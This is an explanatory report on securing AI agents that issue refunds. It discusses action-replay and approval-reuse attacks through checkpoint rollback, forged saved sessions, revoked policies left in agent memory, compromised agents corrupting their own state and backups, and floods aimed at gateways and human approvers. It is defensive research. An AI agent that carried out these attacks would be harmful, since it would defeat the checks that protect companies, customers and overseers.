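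Expiry times still work after a restore because the gateway checks them against a clock, which the restore doesn't change. A five-minute token issued at 09:55 is still invalid at 15:00. The copied key had no expiry time, so only its entry on the revocation list was blocking it.

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats permissions and credentials as part of an agent's persistent state, alongside its memory. The 435 works coded for the paper contain more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, though the paper describes the collection as a map of the field, not a complete count. Truong-Le and colleagues' review of safeguards also found very little on repair and recovery.

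### Paying twice after a restore

Agents also return to earlier states much more often than once a night. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress so that it can go back after a crash or mistake. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent goes back to a checkpoint after acting on the outside world.

Zheng and colleagues describe an attack they call "action replay". In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. Bob now has $1,000, and he can crash the agent again to get more.

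The bank in this example does check for duplicates. It pays a request with reference k only if

k ∉ K

where K is the set of references it has already received. This works for conventional programs that save the reference before sending the request, or compute it in the same way each time, because a retry then carries the same k. Here the checkpoint predates the reference, so the model writes a new one that is not in K. Turning off the random sampling in the model's output doesn't reliably prevent this. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in graphics processors can still change what a model writes.

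They tested the attack on Claude Code, running with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates. The test does not measure how often companies pay twice in practice, because the researchers deliberately placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action.

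Zheng and colleagues also collected users' reports about 12 agent frameworks and found that none of the frameworks guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. The reports describe duplicate emails and customers charged repeatedly. Google's documentation for its agent development kit warns that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it. Many of the reports concern ordinary retries, so they show that the weakness is common but not that attackers are already exploiting it.

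The refund company can avoid most of this by always using the job's number as the idempotency key, rather than letting the model choose one. The 900 restored jobs then carry the same keys as before, and the payment company recognises them if it still has them on record.

A restored agent is harder to deal with. If its conversation returns to a point before it requested the $620 refund, it will probably request the refund again, and the gateway will store the request as a job under a new number. A key based on the order and the item would stay the same, so the payment company would recognise the repeat. The gateway's check for an earlier refund on the order would also catch it, unless the orders database had also been restored.

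### Using an approval twice

The other attack that Zheng and colleagues describe, authority resurrection, needs an insider who can rewind the agent. An employee asks the agent to delete a customer's data, a manager grants a single-use approval, and the agent deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when it had no record of using it, and tells the agent to delete a different customer's data.

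Whether someone can reuse an approval depends on how the service checks it. A stateless check verifies only the digital signature, which stays valid after the approval is used. A stateful check also looks up whether anyone has used the approval before. In the tests, the stateless check accepted both attempts to reuse an approval, and the stateful check rejected every attempt. Two attempts are enough to show the weakness, because a stateless check has no information about earlier use and would accept the same approval any number of times.

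The employee also exploited the approval's failure to name a customer. AID-Guard ties each approval to exact values, so an attacker could not use an approval for one refund to send money to a different card. The attacker could still repeat the same refund if the system lost its record that the approval had been used.

A stateful check is only as reliable as the record it consults. In the experiment, the agent went back to an earlier state but the approval service did not. At the refund company, the approval records also go back to 02:00, so a stateful check would find the $620 approval unused. Zheng and colleagues cite a similar case in real software, a 2024 bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores companies' secrets. In that report, a single-use token reappeared after a restore and nobody could revoke it.

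### Recording effects before the agent returns to an earlier state

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and check those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

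| New call after the restore | What ACRFence would do |
|---|---|
| Same action as before | Return the recorded reply without carrying out the call |
| Different action | Block it, show the earlier action, and require the new attempt to start as an explicit separate branch |
| Reuse of a spent credential | Tell the agent before it makes the call |

The researchers tested the attacks but have not implemented the defence. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could fool it. If a customer of the refund company returned two identical $450 stand mixers from separate orders, the second refund would look much like a repeat of the first, and a model might wrongly suppress it. A fixed rule that compares order and item numbers would be more reliable, but somebody would have to write one for each tool, which ACRFence's model is meant to make unnecessary.

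The company would also have to store the log somewhere the restore does not overwrite. If it restored the log from 02:00 along with everything else, ACRFence would have no record of the refunds paid since then.

### Restored conversations and memories

Old authority can also return as text that the agent reads. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and tested whether the agents' security boundaries hold. When resuming a saved session, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded a forged record as if the user had written it. An attacker who can edit a saved session could therefore add an instruction that the user never gave. The tests show that these agents do not check whether saved records are genuine, but they do not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

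The refund company's gateway ignores claims in the agent's conversation, so a forged message about a manager's approval would not release money. But forged or outdated text can still lead the agent to request refunds that satisfy the gateway's rules. An agent's long-term memory creates the same risk without forgery, because it may contain rules the company has since withdrawn.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five memory systems prevent this. Several such systems use soft revocation, which marks an outdated fact as invalid but keeps it for the record. The researchers gave each system an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. In some tests, they marked the old policy as revoked. In others, the system received both as ordinary text and had to work out that the new policy replaced the old one.

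| Memory system | Researchers marked the policy as revoked | System had to infer the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy by default | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default; returned it with a filter switched off | Recorded none |
| langmem | Kept no revoked policy | Recorded none |
| cognee | Kept no revoked policy | Recorded none |
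| Zep | Not possible to test | Recorded 6 of 9, but did not show applications which facts were revoked |

None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case, but they failed in different ways. langmem and cognee looked safe when the researchers wrote the change directly. When the change arrived as ordinary text, they stored both policies without marking which was current.

The researchers then tested how agents running on nine language models acted on a revoked policy, using Graphiti and mem0 with its filter switched off. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement every time. The agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% between models and did not depend on the model's capability. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the overall rate only to 37%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which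 policy was out of date. When the researchers removed revoked policies before the agent read anything, no agent took the harmful action in any of 1,620 trials.

Results varied widely with the type of action. One revoked policy had let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000, and agents made the prohibited transfer in only 3.9% of trials. The prompt explicitly forbade that transfer, and models may also recognise it as suspicious. In scenarios where no rule in the prompt opposed the action, the rate was 81%. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompt alone. An $80 refund under a withdrawn policy would look ordinary, which suggests that the rate for refunds would be closer to 81%.

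Restoring a backup would be harder to defend against than the cases Shen and colleagues tested, which did not include restores. Suppose the refund company has a rule that lets customers keep faulty kettles after a refund, withdraws it at noon, and then restores the agent's memory from a 02:00 backup. The old rule returns without a revocation mark, so a filter that looks for such marks would not remove it. The researchers also built a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting facts, but it would not help here because the backup lacks the replacement rule that would conflict with the old one.

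### Attackers who can reach the backups

An attacker may also damage the backups. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that run on a user's own machine and can edit their own memory, instructions and configuration. A compromised agent can use its legitimate permissions to corrupt these files. If the agent's operating-system account can also write to the backups, the agent can destroy them too.

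For each test, the researchers made a backup, added one legitimate update, corrupted the agent's files and attempted a restore.

| Where the backup was stored | Attack on the agent's files only | Attack that also destroyed backups |
|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's own account | Restored | Lost |
| In storage the agent could not write to | Restored | Restored |

The protected storage also allowed a complete restore after eight other types of attack. These results assume that the operating system and the backup software are trustworthy. They cover only one Linux setup, but the conclusion should apply widely, since an agent cannot delete files it has no way to reach.

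Every successful restore discarded the legitimate update because the researchers had designed the test that way. To estimate the loss in normal use, they looked at 236 sessions without attacks. The median session changed one file or similar object, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 depending on the kind of work.

Chen and colleagues leave open how to choose a trustworthy backup, which requires knowing when the corruption began. Their tests of attack detectors suggest that this is difficult. One detector caught all 55 attacks but also raised an alarm in 58 of 60 harmless sessions. Two others each raised three false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks.

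The choice is even harder when the backup contains records of authority. Suppose an attacker entered the refund company's systems on Monday and the company discovered the intrusion on Wednesday. Restoring Sunday's backup is the safest way to remove the attacker's changes, but it also undoes every revocation the company made on Wednesday to shut the attacker out.

Signing the backups would let the company detect an altered backup, but not the replacement of the newest backup with an older genuine one, whose signature is still valid. To detect the substitution, the company needs information about the latest state stored somewhere else.

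### Records that the restore cannot overwrite

The most direct remedy is to record each revocation and each used approval in a separate store that only accepts additions. This store should have its own disks and administrators, and the restore procedure should have no permission to change it. After the restore at 15:00, the gateway would read every entry since 02:00 and find both the revoked key and the used approval.

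The gateway should record the approval as used before it pays. If it paid first and then crashed before recording the payment, the approval would appear unused. As in AID-Guard, the gateway should also treat the approval as used until the payment company confirms what happened.

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) apply the same principle to agents that change their own code. If such an agent returns to an earlier version, the restored code counts as a new version, with a new sequence number and a new authorisation. Restoring it does not reset the agent's past spending. The ledger that records this is outside the agent, so the agent cannot edit it.

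For a spending limit, the rule amounts to

A ≤ G − Σ sᵢ

where A is the restored version's allowance, G is the original grant, and sᵢ is what version i has already spent. Suppose the refund agent may pay out $20,000 a day and has paid $14,000 by noon, when a faulty update forces the company to return to yesterday's version. The restored version may pay at most $6,000 more. If it received yesterday's authority along with yesterday's code, the total for the day could reach $34,000.

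Zhu and Wang prove that a rollback cannot recreate spent authority under this protocol, given several assumptions. One is that the ledger's state is durable and never goes backwards, so the protocol only works if the ledger survives the restore. In their tests, two versions of the system each made the specified decision in all 32 planned cases, and the system handled 16 simulated crashes correctly. The prototype does not check callers' identities, so a real deployment would have to add this check.

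### Checking permissions when the action happens

An agent that resumes after a failure may carry out a plan that it made under permissions it no longer has. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of handling this: a static design, in which the agent relied on the permissions from the start of its session, and a live design that checked permissions again immediately before each sensitive action.

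The researchers scripted 112 actions involving files, uploads, database queries and payments, all of which relied on outdated authority. In each case, something had changed after the agent made its plan. For example, someone had revoked or narrowed the permission, or the service that confirms permissions had become unreachable.

| Test | Static design | Live design |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under outdated authority, rejected | 0 of 112 | 112 of 112 |
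| Legitimate recovery with valid authority, completed | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Legitimate recovery after renewing outdated evidence, completed | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The zero was expected because the static design had no way to detect these changes. The live checks did not block legitimate work, which is the more useful result. The tests ran on one machine with a local payment ledger, and no language model chose the actions. Ma and colleagues say the tests do not cover revocation across the many machines of a production system.

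A live check alone would not have protected the refund company. The restored revocation list does not include the copied key, so a gateway that checks that list at 15:00 will treat the key as valid. For the check to work, the gateway has to consult the separate store.

### Detecting old state with a counter

The separate store could also fail, or an administrator could restore it by mistake. A counter that can only rise provides a way to notice. Each time the company changes anyone's authority, it raises the counter and saves the new value with its records. When the gateway starts, it compares the saved value v with the counter's current value c, and accepts the records only if

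v = c

Suppose the counter stood at 41 at 02:00 and the company made 16 changes before the disk failed. The restored records contain 41 but the counter is at 57, so the gateway refuses to process refunds. The counter shows that 16 changes are missing, though not what they were.

*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. Each device sends numbered reports about the software it is running. If a device goes back to an old state and reuses numbers, a reader may not notice a missing report. The researchers forced five devices back to an old state 150 times for each recovery method. The times in the table come from separate tests of ordinary restarts.

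| Recovery method | Report numbers reused in 150 rollbacks | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the saved state | 19,200 | 1.40 ms |
| Compare it with a hardware counter | 0 | 10.39 ms |
| Discard it and start again with new keys | 0 | 5.63 ms |

The hardware counter detected the old state in all 150 rollbacks. These devices are much simpler than an agent deployment, where several databases may be restored to different points in time, but the comparison should work the same way as long as the company raises the counter for every change that matters.

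Hardware counters wear out, however. Das and colleagues assume a limit of 500,000 writes. They calculate that a device sending one report a second for ten years must reserve at least 631 report numbers with each write. If the refund company raised such a counter at every gateway check, 40 checks a second would use up the limit in about three and a half hours. Raising it only for revocations and policy changes is much more practical, since even 100 changes a day would take more than 13 years to reach the limit. Used approvals are more frequent, so they belong in the separate store.

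### New keys after a restore

If the company cannot find out which revocations are missing, it can replace all the keys. Das and colleagues call their version fresh-epoch recovery. After a restart, the device discards its old state and agrees on new keys with the controller. The controller also records the last report it received and the last one it saved permanently, so any loss is visible. In two interrupted sessions, the devices lost 22 and 34 reports, and the system raised an error both times.

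At the refund company, replacing the agents' keys would disable the copied key even if nobody remembered revoking it. Replacing the gateway's signing key would invalidate the 900 old jobs and every earlier approval. This is safe, but some of the restored jobs might still need to be paid. The gateway could recheck the 900 jobs in 22.5 seconds, but managers would need far longer to reapprove the refunds above $500.

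The list of accepted keys is itself a record of authority, so a second restore could bring the old keys back. The company should raise the counter whenever it replaces keys and make a new backup soon afterwards.

### Reconciling with outside services

Restoring the refund company's backup does not change the payment company's records, so the refund company can request a list of every refund since 02:00 and compare it with the restored queue and approvals. It would find that all 900 jobs were paid and that the $620 approval was used. If a payment is still in progress, the refund company should hold that job until the payment company reports a final result.

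The payment company's records don't show revoked keys or policy changes. Some tools also offer no reliable way to look up past actions. For those, the refund company would need its own log of effects, like the one in ACRFence. The table compares how the remedies would deal with the refund company's four problems. The entries are inferences from the designs, not test results.

| Remedy | Copied key | Used $620 approval | 900 paid jobs | Old refund policy |
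|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store of revocations and used approvals | Refuses it | Marks it as used | No effect, unless the store also covers jobs | No effect, unless the store also covers policy |
| Live check against restored records | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Counter outside the backup | Blocks it until staff repair the records | Blocks it until staff repair the records | Blocks them until staff repair the records | Reveals that the policy may be old |
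| New keys for agents and gateway | Disables it | Invalidates it | Invalidates them | No effect |
| Reconciliation with the payment company | No effect | Marks it as used | Marks them as paid | No effect |

Only the counter responds to all four problems, by stopping refunds until someone fixes the records. The old policy needs its own remedy, which can be as simple as keeping every version in a separate repository and reinstalling the latest one.

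The company should finish these repairs before it lets any workers start. At 20 refunds a second, the workers would get through the 900 restored jobs in 45 seconds, so nobody would have time to intervene. When the gateway and the payment component start after a restore, they should therefore refuse all refunds until a member of staff confirms that the records are current.

The company could check whether this works by rehearsing a restore on a copy of the system connected to the payment provider's test service. It could make a backup, revoke a test key, use a test approval and restore the backup. It should then try the key and the approval again to check that the gateway rejects both. A restore test that only compares files would pass even if the gateway accepted them.

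## Denial of service against verification

A gateway that refuses every refund it cannot check protects the company's money, but it also lets an attacker stop refunds by disrupting the checks. The attacker can do this without stealing a credential or forging an approval.

Some attackers, such as extortionists, want legitimate work to stop. Others want the company to give up checking. A fraudster, for example, gains a great deal if a slow gateway angers thousands of customers and a manager responds by switching the checks off for an afternoon. Software can make the same mistake, as METR's web application did when its login check failed open.

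Slow checks can also gradually lead people to avoid them. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavyweight controls lead staff to set up unregistered agents that use shared keys and bypass the company's gateway. They recommend making the controlled route easier to use than the uncontrolled one, so a fast gateway has some security value even when nobody is attacking it.

### Five targets

| Target | What the attacker does | Effect on refunds |
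|---|---|---|
| Policy gateway | Sends many requests, or a few that take a long time to check | All protected actions wait |
| Token issuer | Triggers many jobs that each need a new credential | Workers hold approved jobs that they cannot carry out |
| Revocation service | Floods it, or cuts the connection to it | The gateway cannot tell whether a permission is still valid |
| Model-based checker | Makes each assessment slower | Every agent that shares the checker waits |
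| Human approvers | Requests many refunds above $500 | Managers fall behind or review less carefully |

The token issuer's limit may be outside the company's control. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program, the Broker, that changes a company's cloud systems on behalf of agents that have no credentials to do so themselves. A separate approval service first gives the agent a signed certificate for one specific change. The Broker checks the certificate, gets a short-lived credential and makes the change. On Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, the Broker handled up to 820 requests a second, limited mainly by its database. On Amazon's cloud it peaked at 240 a second because Amazon's token service began rejecting requests. Running more copies of the Broker would probably not have raised that limit.

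Model-based checkers are much slower than fixed rules. *aiAuthZ*, which applies a written policy, decides in microseconds, while a language model has to read the request and write an assessment. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could make such checkers produce 13 to 63 times as much text and slow an agent up to 148-fold, while other agents that shared the checker waited. If the refund company added a model to judge whether complaints were plausible, it should run the model only on requests that had already passed the gateway's rules.

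### How delay grows near capacity

Earlier examples treated 40 checks a second as the gateway's limit. Suppose instead that 40 is the normal number of requests and that the gateway can complete 50. The simplest standard model of a queue, called M/M/1, shows why the company needs this margin. It assumes that:

- requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate;
- checking times vary at random, with many short checks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
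- one gateway handles requests in order of arrival;
- the queue has no maximum length, and nobody leaves it.

If requests arrive more slowly than the gateway can complete them, the average time settles at

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the gateway's capacity, λ is the arrival rate, and T is the average time from arrival to decision, including the check itself.

| Requests a second | Average time | Average number of requests waiting or in progress |
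|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 seconds | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 seconds | 9 |
| 49 | 1 second | 49 |
| 50 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

At 49 requests a second, one more request a second would keep the gateway's queue from ever reaching a stable length, even though a one-second delay would not bother anyone waiting for a refund.

An attacker can fill the gateway with fewer requests by making each one slower to check. If the gateway can check 50 requests a second, an average check takes 20 milliseconds, so 40 ordinary requests a second use 0.8 seconds of every second. One additional request a second that takes ten times as long to check uses the remaining 0.2 seconds, as much as ten ordinary requests would.

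If every check took ten times as long, capacity would fall to 5 a second and the backlog would grow by (40 − 5) × 60 = 2,100 requests a minute. An attacker could cause this without attacking the gateway itself, because the gateway fetches each order record from the orders database. Slowing that database, perhaps through the shop's public search page, would slow every check.

Recovery takes longer than the attack. A ten-minute attack would leave 21,000 requests waiting. Once checks returned to normal speed, the gateway would have only 10 checks a second to spare for the backlog, so clearing it would take 35 minutes. Retries could make this worse. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a week of records from coding agents in which 9% of turns led to retries after a failure. Those turns used about four times as much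 computing as the median turn.

The company can also cause a surge itself. The Broker uses one global counter for revocations, so raising it invalidates every unused certificate and agents have to apply again. If the refund company did the same while 900 jobs were waiting, the gateway would have to recheck all 900 with its spare capacity, which would take 90 seconds.

The M/M/1 model is more useful for showing how delay grows with load than for predicting actual delays. Attackers send requests in bursts, which cause longer delays than the formula gives. But if every check took the same time, requests would spend about half as long in the queue as the formula gives.

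### Failing open and failing closed

A system that fails open allows an action it cannot check, while one that fails closed refuses it.

Web browsers are an older example of failing open. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuing authority can revoke, for example after a theft. Browsers that asked the authority's server whether a certificate had been revoked commonly accepted it if the server did not answer, because refusing it would have cut users off from ordinary websites whenever the server had an outage. But an attacker who impersonates a website with a stolen certificate usually has to intercept the user's traffic, and can then block the query too. The check was therefore likely to fail in the attack it was meant to stop.

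The Broker, by contrast, requests the current counter from the revocation service every 5 seconds and keeps each answer for no more than 5 seconds. If it cannot reach the service, it treats the certificate as no longer valid. In He and Yu's simulation of 1,000 requests during a loss of connection, the Broker refused every request after its copy of the counter expired.

However, anyone who can cut the connection can stop all the agents' changes within about 5 seconds. He and Yu acknowledge that the Broker is a single point of failure and recommend running copies in several places. With their two settings, a single late answer could also interrupt service. The refund company could ask every 5 seconds but keep each answer for 15, so that service would continue through two missed answers. But during an outage, a thief with a revoked permission could request up to 600 refunds instead of 200 before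 the gateway stopped accepting the permission.

Strict checks can also let an attacker block work without a flood. The Broker refuses a change if the affected system no longer matches its state at the time of approval. When it tolerated no differences, it refused requests even if someone had changed only a description or label. An attacker who could edit those fields could keep blocking legitimate changes. The Broker can compare only relevant details and allow some difference, but somebody has to decide which details matter. At the refund company, the gateway should compare the amount, the card and any earlier refund, and ignore a delivery note that the customer can edit.

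He and Yu provide an emergency route for outages. An authorised person signs an override, and the Broker checks the signature and a separate emergency policy before it acts. The Broker also raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. This is much safer than switching off the checks, because each override covers only one request. But an attacker may cause an outage to push staff onto this route, so the route needs its own limits, and agents must have no access to its credentials.

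### Reducing service instead of relaxing checks

A system can also continue with fewer functions. The contract-centred architecture of Liu and colleagues separates what an agent can do from the software that permits it and the machines that run it. Under their rule, if the trusted control software has trouble, the system "degrades by reducing capability rather than widening governance", which means it may stop offering some actions but should not allow any action under looser rules than usual.

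The rule is sensible, but little evidence supports it so far. Liu and colleagues tested a small model of their data-access rules on 1,024 combinations of simulated faults, and it behaved as specified. They did not test how the whole system behaves under overload, and they describe their main hypothesis as untested.

The right response depends on the action. The table applies all three approaches to the refund company when the gateway cannot complete a check.

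| Action | Fail open | Fail closed | Reduced service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an order | May disclose the order to the wrong person | The customer gets no answer | Acknowledge the email without giving order details |
| Refund up to $500 | Loses up to $500 on each false request | The customer waits | Record the request and check it later |
| Refund above $500 | Pays a large sum without a manager's approval | The customer waits | Record the request; use the emergency route for urgent cases |
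| Revoke a credential | Lets an attacker disable honest workers | A thief keeps using the credential | Accept revocations only from security staff, over a separate connection |

Refunds should fail closed, since an honest customer can usually wait a few hours for money but the company may never recover a false payment. But refusing a revocation request leaves the old credentials active, so the company needs a way to revoke them that does not depend on the overloaded gateway.

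A small allowance for unchecked refunds during an outage would mostly go to an attacker. For example, the company could permit refunds of $20 or less, up to a total of $1,000. At 40 requests a second, an attacker would use up the allowance with 50 refunds of $20 in 1.25 seconds. Since an attacker can also cause outages, the company should expect to lose the full $1,000 each time while serving almost no real customers.

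### Limits on the size and cost of a check

The gateway can cap the size of a request and the time it spends on each check. A refund request contains little more than an order number, an amount and a card, so a one-kilobyte limit would not block honest requests. A time limit is harder to set. If the company stopped each check after 100 milliseconds, an attacker would need two slow requests a second instead of one to use up the spare capacity. But under the M/M/1 assumptions, about 0.7% of ordinary checks take longer than that, so about 16 honest requests a minute would fail. The gateway must refuse or postpone any request whose check times out, because otherwise an attacker could get a false request allowed by making it slow to check.

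The Agent Identity Protocol (*AIP*, Prakash 2026) lets one agent pass part of its authority to another by adding a signed block of narrower rules to a token. The service that receives the token has to evaluate the rules in every block, so a malicious agent could write rules that keep the service busy for a long time. AIP therefore limits how complex the rules can be, and it has three levels of rules.

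| Level | Permitted rules | Limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four fixed forms: permitted tools, spending ceiling, number of delegations and expiry time | The forms themselves |
| Standard | Combined conditions and membership of lists | No rules that refer back to themselves |
| Advanced | The full rule language | 1,000 rounds of evaluation |

A service that does not support the advanced level must reject a token that uses it. If the service ignored the rules it could not read, the token would permit more than its author intended.

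Prakash recommends the simple level as the default and says it removes this risk entirely, but describes the risk as only partially mitigated for the protocol as a whole. The cap on rounds does not limit the work within each round. None of the 600 attacks in the evaluation was designed to exhaust the service; they tested other failures, such as forged tokens and attempts to widen permissions.

Normal checks are fast. In the tests, a token for a single step took 0.05 milliseconds to verify in the faster of two implementations, and a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond in both.

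The simple level gains its safety by limiting what its rules can express. None of its four forms can require a refund to go to the card used for the purchase. Its spending ceiling applies to each token and keeps no running total. The refund company would still need its gateway to check the card and track total spending.

An attacker could also keep a service that uses AIP waiting. To verify some tokens, the service must first fetch the issuer's identity document from a web address in the token, and the attacker could give the address of a very slow site. The company could prevent this by storing the documents of approved issuers in advance, but it would then have to reject tokens from all other issuers.

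### Cheap checks first

The order of checks determines how much work a bad request causes. The table gives the Broker's median times for a change on Amazon's cloud.

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Verify the signature, read the certificate and match the request to it | 0.28 ms |
| Check the revocation counter in local memory | 0.03 ms |
| Reserve the certificate's single use in the database | 3.2 ms |
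| Compare the system's current state with its approved state | 85.3 ms |
| Obtain a short-lived credential | 46.7 ms |

He and Yu report 46.7 milliseconds for the last step in their tables but 105.2 milliseconds in their text. With either figure, the Broker can reject a forged certificate in a small fraction of the time a valid request takes, because it checks the signature before contacting other services.

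Refusing a request still uses resources, because the Broker signs and stores a record of every refusal. In a separate test, saving a record took 3.5 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as the checks on the certificate. The Broker does not have to wait for the save to finish, but a flood of forgeries could still overload the database. He and Yu's throughput tests used valid requests, so they did not measure how the Broker would perform during such a flood. The refund company could save one summary for each hundred identical refusals, but investigators would then have less detail.

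At the refund company, the gateway should check the size and format of a request, then the customer's quota and the revocation list, before fetching the order record. It should ask a manager last, so that managers don't spend time on refunds for orders that do not exist. This ordering does little against a fraudster with a genuine order, whose requests pass the early checks. Quick refusals may also help an attacker work out which check a request failed, so the gateway should give the same answer for every failure.

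### Quotas and reserved capacity

OWASP recommends quotas, which limit how many requests one person or organisation can make, and a limit on the rate of requests in each agent session. It also warns that agents can start new tasks and other agents by themselves, which multiplies the load.

The refund company should set a quota for each customer. A quota for each session would not limit an attacker if every email starts a new session. A single quota for the whole agent would be worse, because one attacker could use it up and block every customer. If each account can make three refund requests an hour, an attacker needs 12,000 accounts to add ten ordinary requests a second. With requests that take ten times as long to check, 1,200 accounts would create the same load, so the company should count each slow check as several requests.

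The gateway must take the customer's identity from the email service rather than from the agent, because a compromised agent could use up other customers' quotas and lock them out. Quotas also delay some honest customers, such as a restaurant that returns a dozen appliances after closing down. Staff would need a way to raise that customer's limit without raising everyone's.

Reserved capacity keeps part of the system free for essential work. Suppose the company reserves 5 of the gateway's 50 checks a second for security staff. Refunds then have a capacity of 45 checks a second, and their average time at 40 requests a second doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. That is a very small delay for refunds, and it is worth accepting so that staff can change permissions during an attack.

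The contract-centred architecture includes priority queues, which let urgent requests go ahead of others without leaving capacity idle. The agent must not be able to mark its own requests as urgent, or an attacker could use it to flood the priority queue. The design also uses backpressure, which makes senders slow down when a service is busy. The refund company could do this by limiting the gateway's queue to 100 requests and telling further senders to try later. At 50 checks a second, nobody in the queue would wait much more than 2 seconds. Some honest senders would have to try again, but they would know immediately instead of waiting for an answer that might never come.

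### Cached decisions

A service can avoid repeating a check by keeping the result for a short time. The Broker took 0.03 milliseconds to check its stored copy of the revocation counter and 2.4 milliseconds to query the revocation service. The stored copy also lets the Broker keep working through a very short outage, but it delays revocations. In He and Yu's tests, revocations took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most.

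A shorter expiry reduces that delay but puts more load on the revocation service. If each of the refund company's 600 workers refreshed its copy every 5 minutes, the service would receive 2 requests a second, compared with 120 if they refreshed every 5 seconds. The workers should refresh at slightly different times, so that they don't all contact the service together when it recovers from an outage.

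The company should not cache everything. A revocation list that is a few seconds old exposes it to a limited loss, but a cached answer that an approval is unused could let two workers use the same approval, so the gateway has to check the approval's record every time. Caching a refusal for a minute is safer and would stop an attacker from forcing the gateway to repeat the same resource-intensive check, but a customer whose problem staff had just fixed might have to wait for the old refusal to expire.

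How long the workers' own credentials should last during an issuer outage depends on what else the company needs to withdraw quickly.

### Protecting human approvers

People are the easiest of the five targets to overload. Suppose four managers review refunds above $500, and each refund takes one manager two minutes. Together they can review 120 an hour, and 90 normally arrive. A compromised agent then requests 150 more each hour on other customers' genuine orders. One extra request every 24 seconds barely affects the gateway, but the managers now receive 240 an hour, twice what they can handle. Either their backlog grows by 120 an hour or they spend only one minute on each refund.

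The second outcome is more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. Customers receive their money on time, and the records show an approval for every large refund. OWASP describes decision fatigue, rushed approvals and reduced scrutiny, but gives no figures for how quickly judgement declines. It also describes an attacker who obscures important information on the approval screen or creates artificial time pressure.

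Batching can save some of the managers' time. The gateway could group requests by customer or product, remove duplicates, and present them once an hour. A manager who sees 30 refund requests for the same espresso machine in one list is much more likely to suspect an attack than one who sees them separately between other tasks.

Batching also delays refunds, by half an hour on average if the gateway presents a batch every hour. It makes a careless approval more expensive, since one approval of 20 refunds at $620 each would release $12,400. A fraudster may also try to hide one false refund among 19 valid ones. The manager should therefore approve a list of exact orders, amounts and cards, and the company should cap the total value of each batch.

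OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can concentrate on the unusual ones, with thresholds that adjust to risk, confidence and context. This makes sense as long as queue length does not affect the threshold. If the company raised its limit from $500 to $1,000 whenever managers fell behind, an attacker could flood them with requests and then get a $900 refund without approval. When managers fall behind, the company should keep the threshold where it is and let the large refunds wait.

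## Choosing controls when attackers combine and controls conflict

When managers fall behind, holding large refunds protects the refund company's money but slows its service. Many of the company's other controls involve a similar trade-off, and some interfere with each other.

### The completed threat model

For each attacker position, the table gives the most damaging protected action and the control that best limits it. The entries are inferences from the designs, not test results. The payment component is a small program written by the company. It holds the payment company's credential and sends each refund.

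| Position | What the attacker holds | Worst protected action | Main control | What the control trusts | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised agent | The choice of tool calls | Refunds on many genuine orders | Gateway matches each refund to an order and a complaint | Gateway, orders database, email service | Refunds for appliances that work |
| Malicious payments plugin | The last step before payment | An approved $620 refund sent to another card | Payment component replaces the plugin | Payment component | Other plugins can still leak data |
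| Compromised middleware | Every message it relays | A refund on a different genuine order | Gateway fetches the order and complaint itself | Gateway, orders database, email service | Copied conversations |
| Stolen worker credential | A token that services accept | Refunds that nobody approved | Payment component pays only for jobs the gateway signed | Payment component, gateway's signing key | The thief can submit approved jobs early |
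| Compromised queue worker | Stored jobs and the worker's credentials | Refunds that no job describes | The same check of the gateway's signature | Payment component, gateway's signing key | Dropped or delayed jobs |
| Restored backup | Authority the company had withdrawn | Refunds requested with a revoked key | Separate store of revocations | The store and the restore procedure | Changes that nobody recorded there |
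| Overloaded checks | The means to delay verification | Any refund, if staff switch off the checks | Refusing unchecked refunds, with quotas and reserved capacity | Gateway, and staff who keep to the procedure | Honest customers wait |
| Compromised gateway | The power to approve jobs | Any refund, in any amount | Payment component pays only the original card, up to a daily cap | Payment component, payment company's records | Losses up to the cap |

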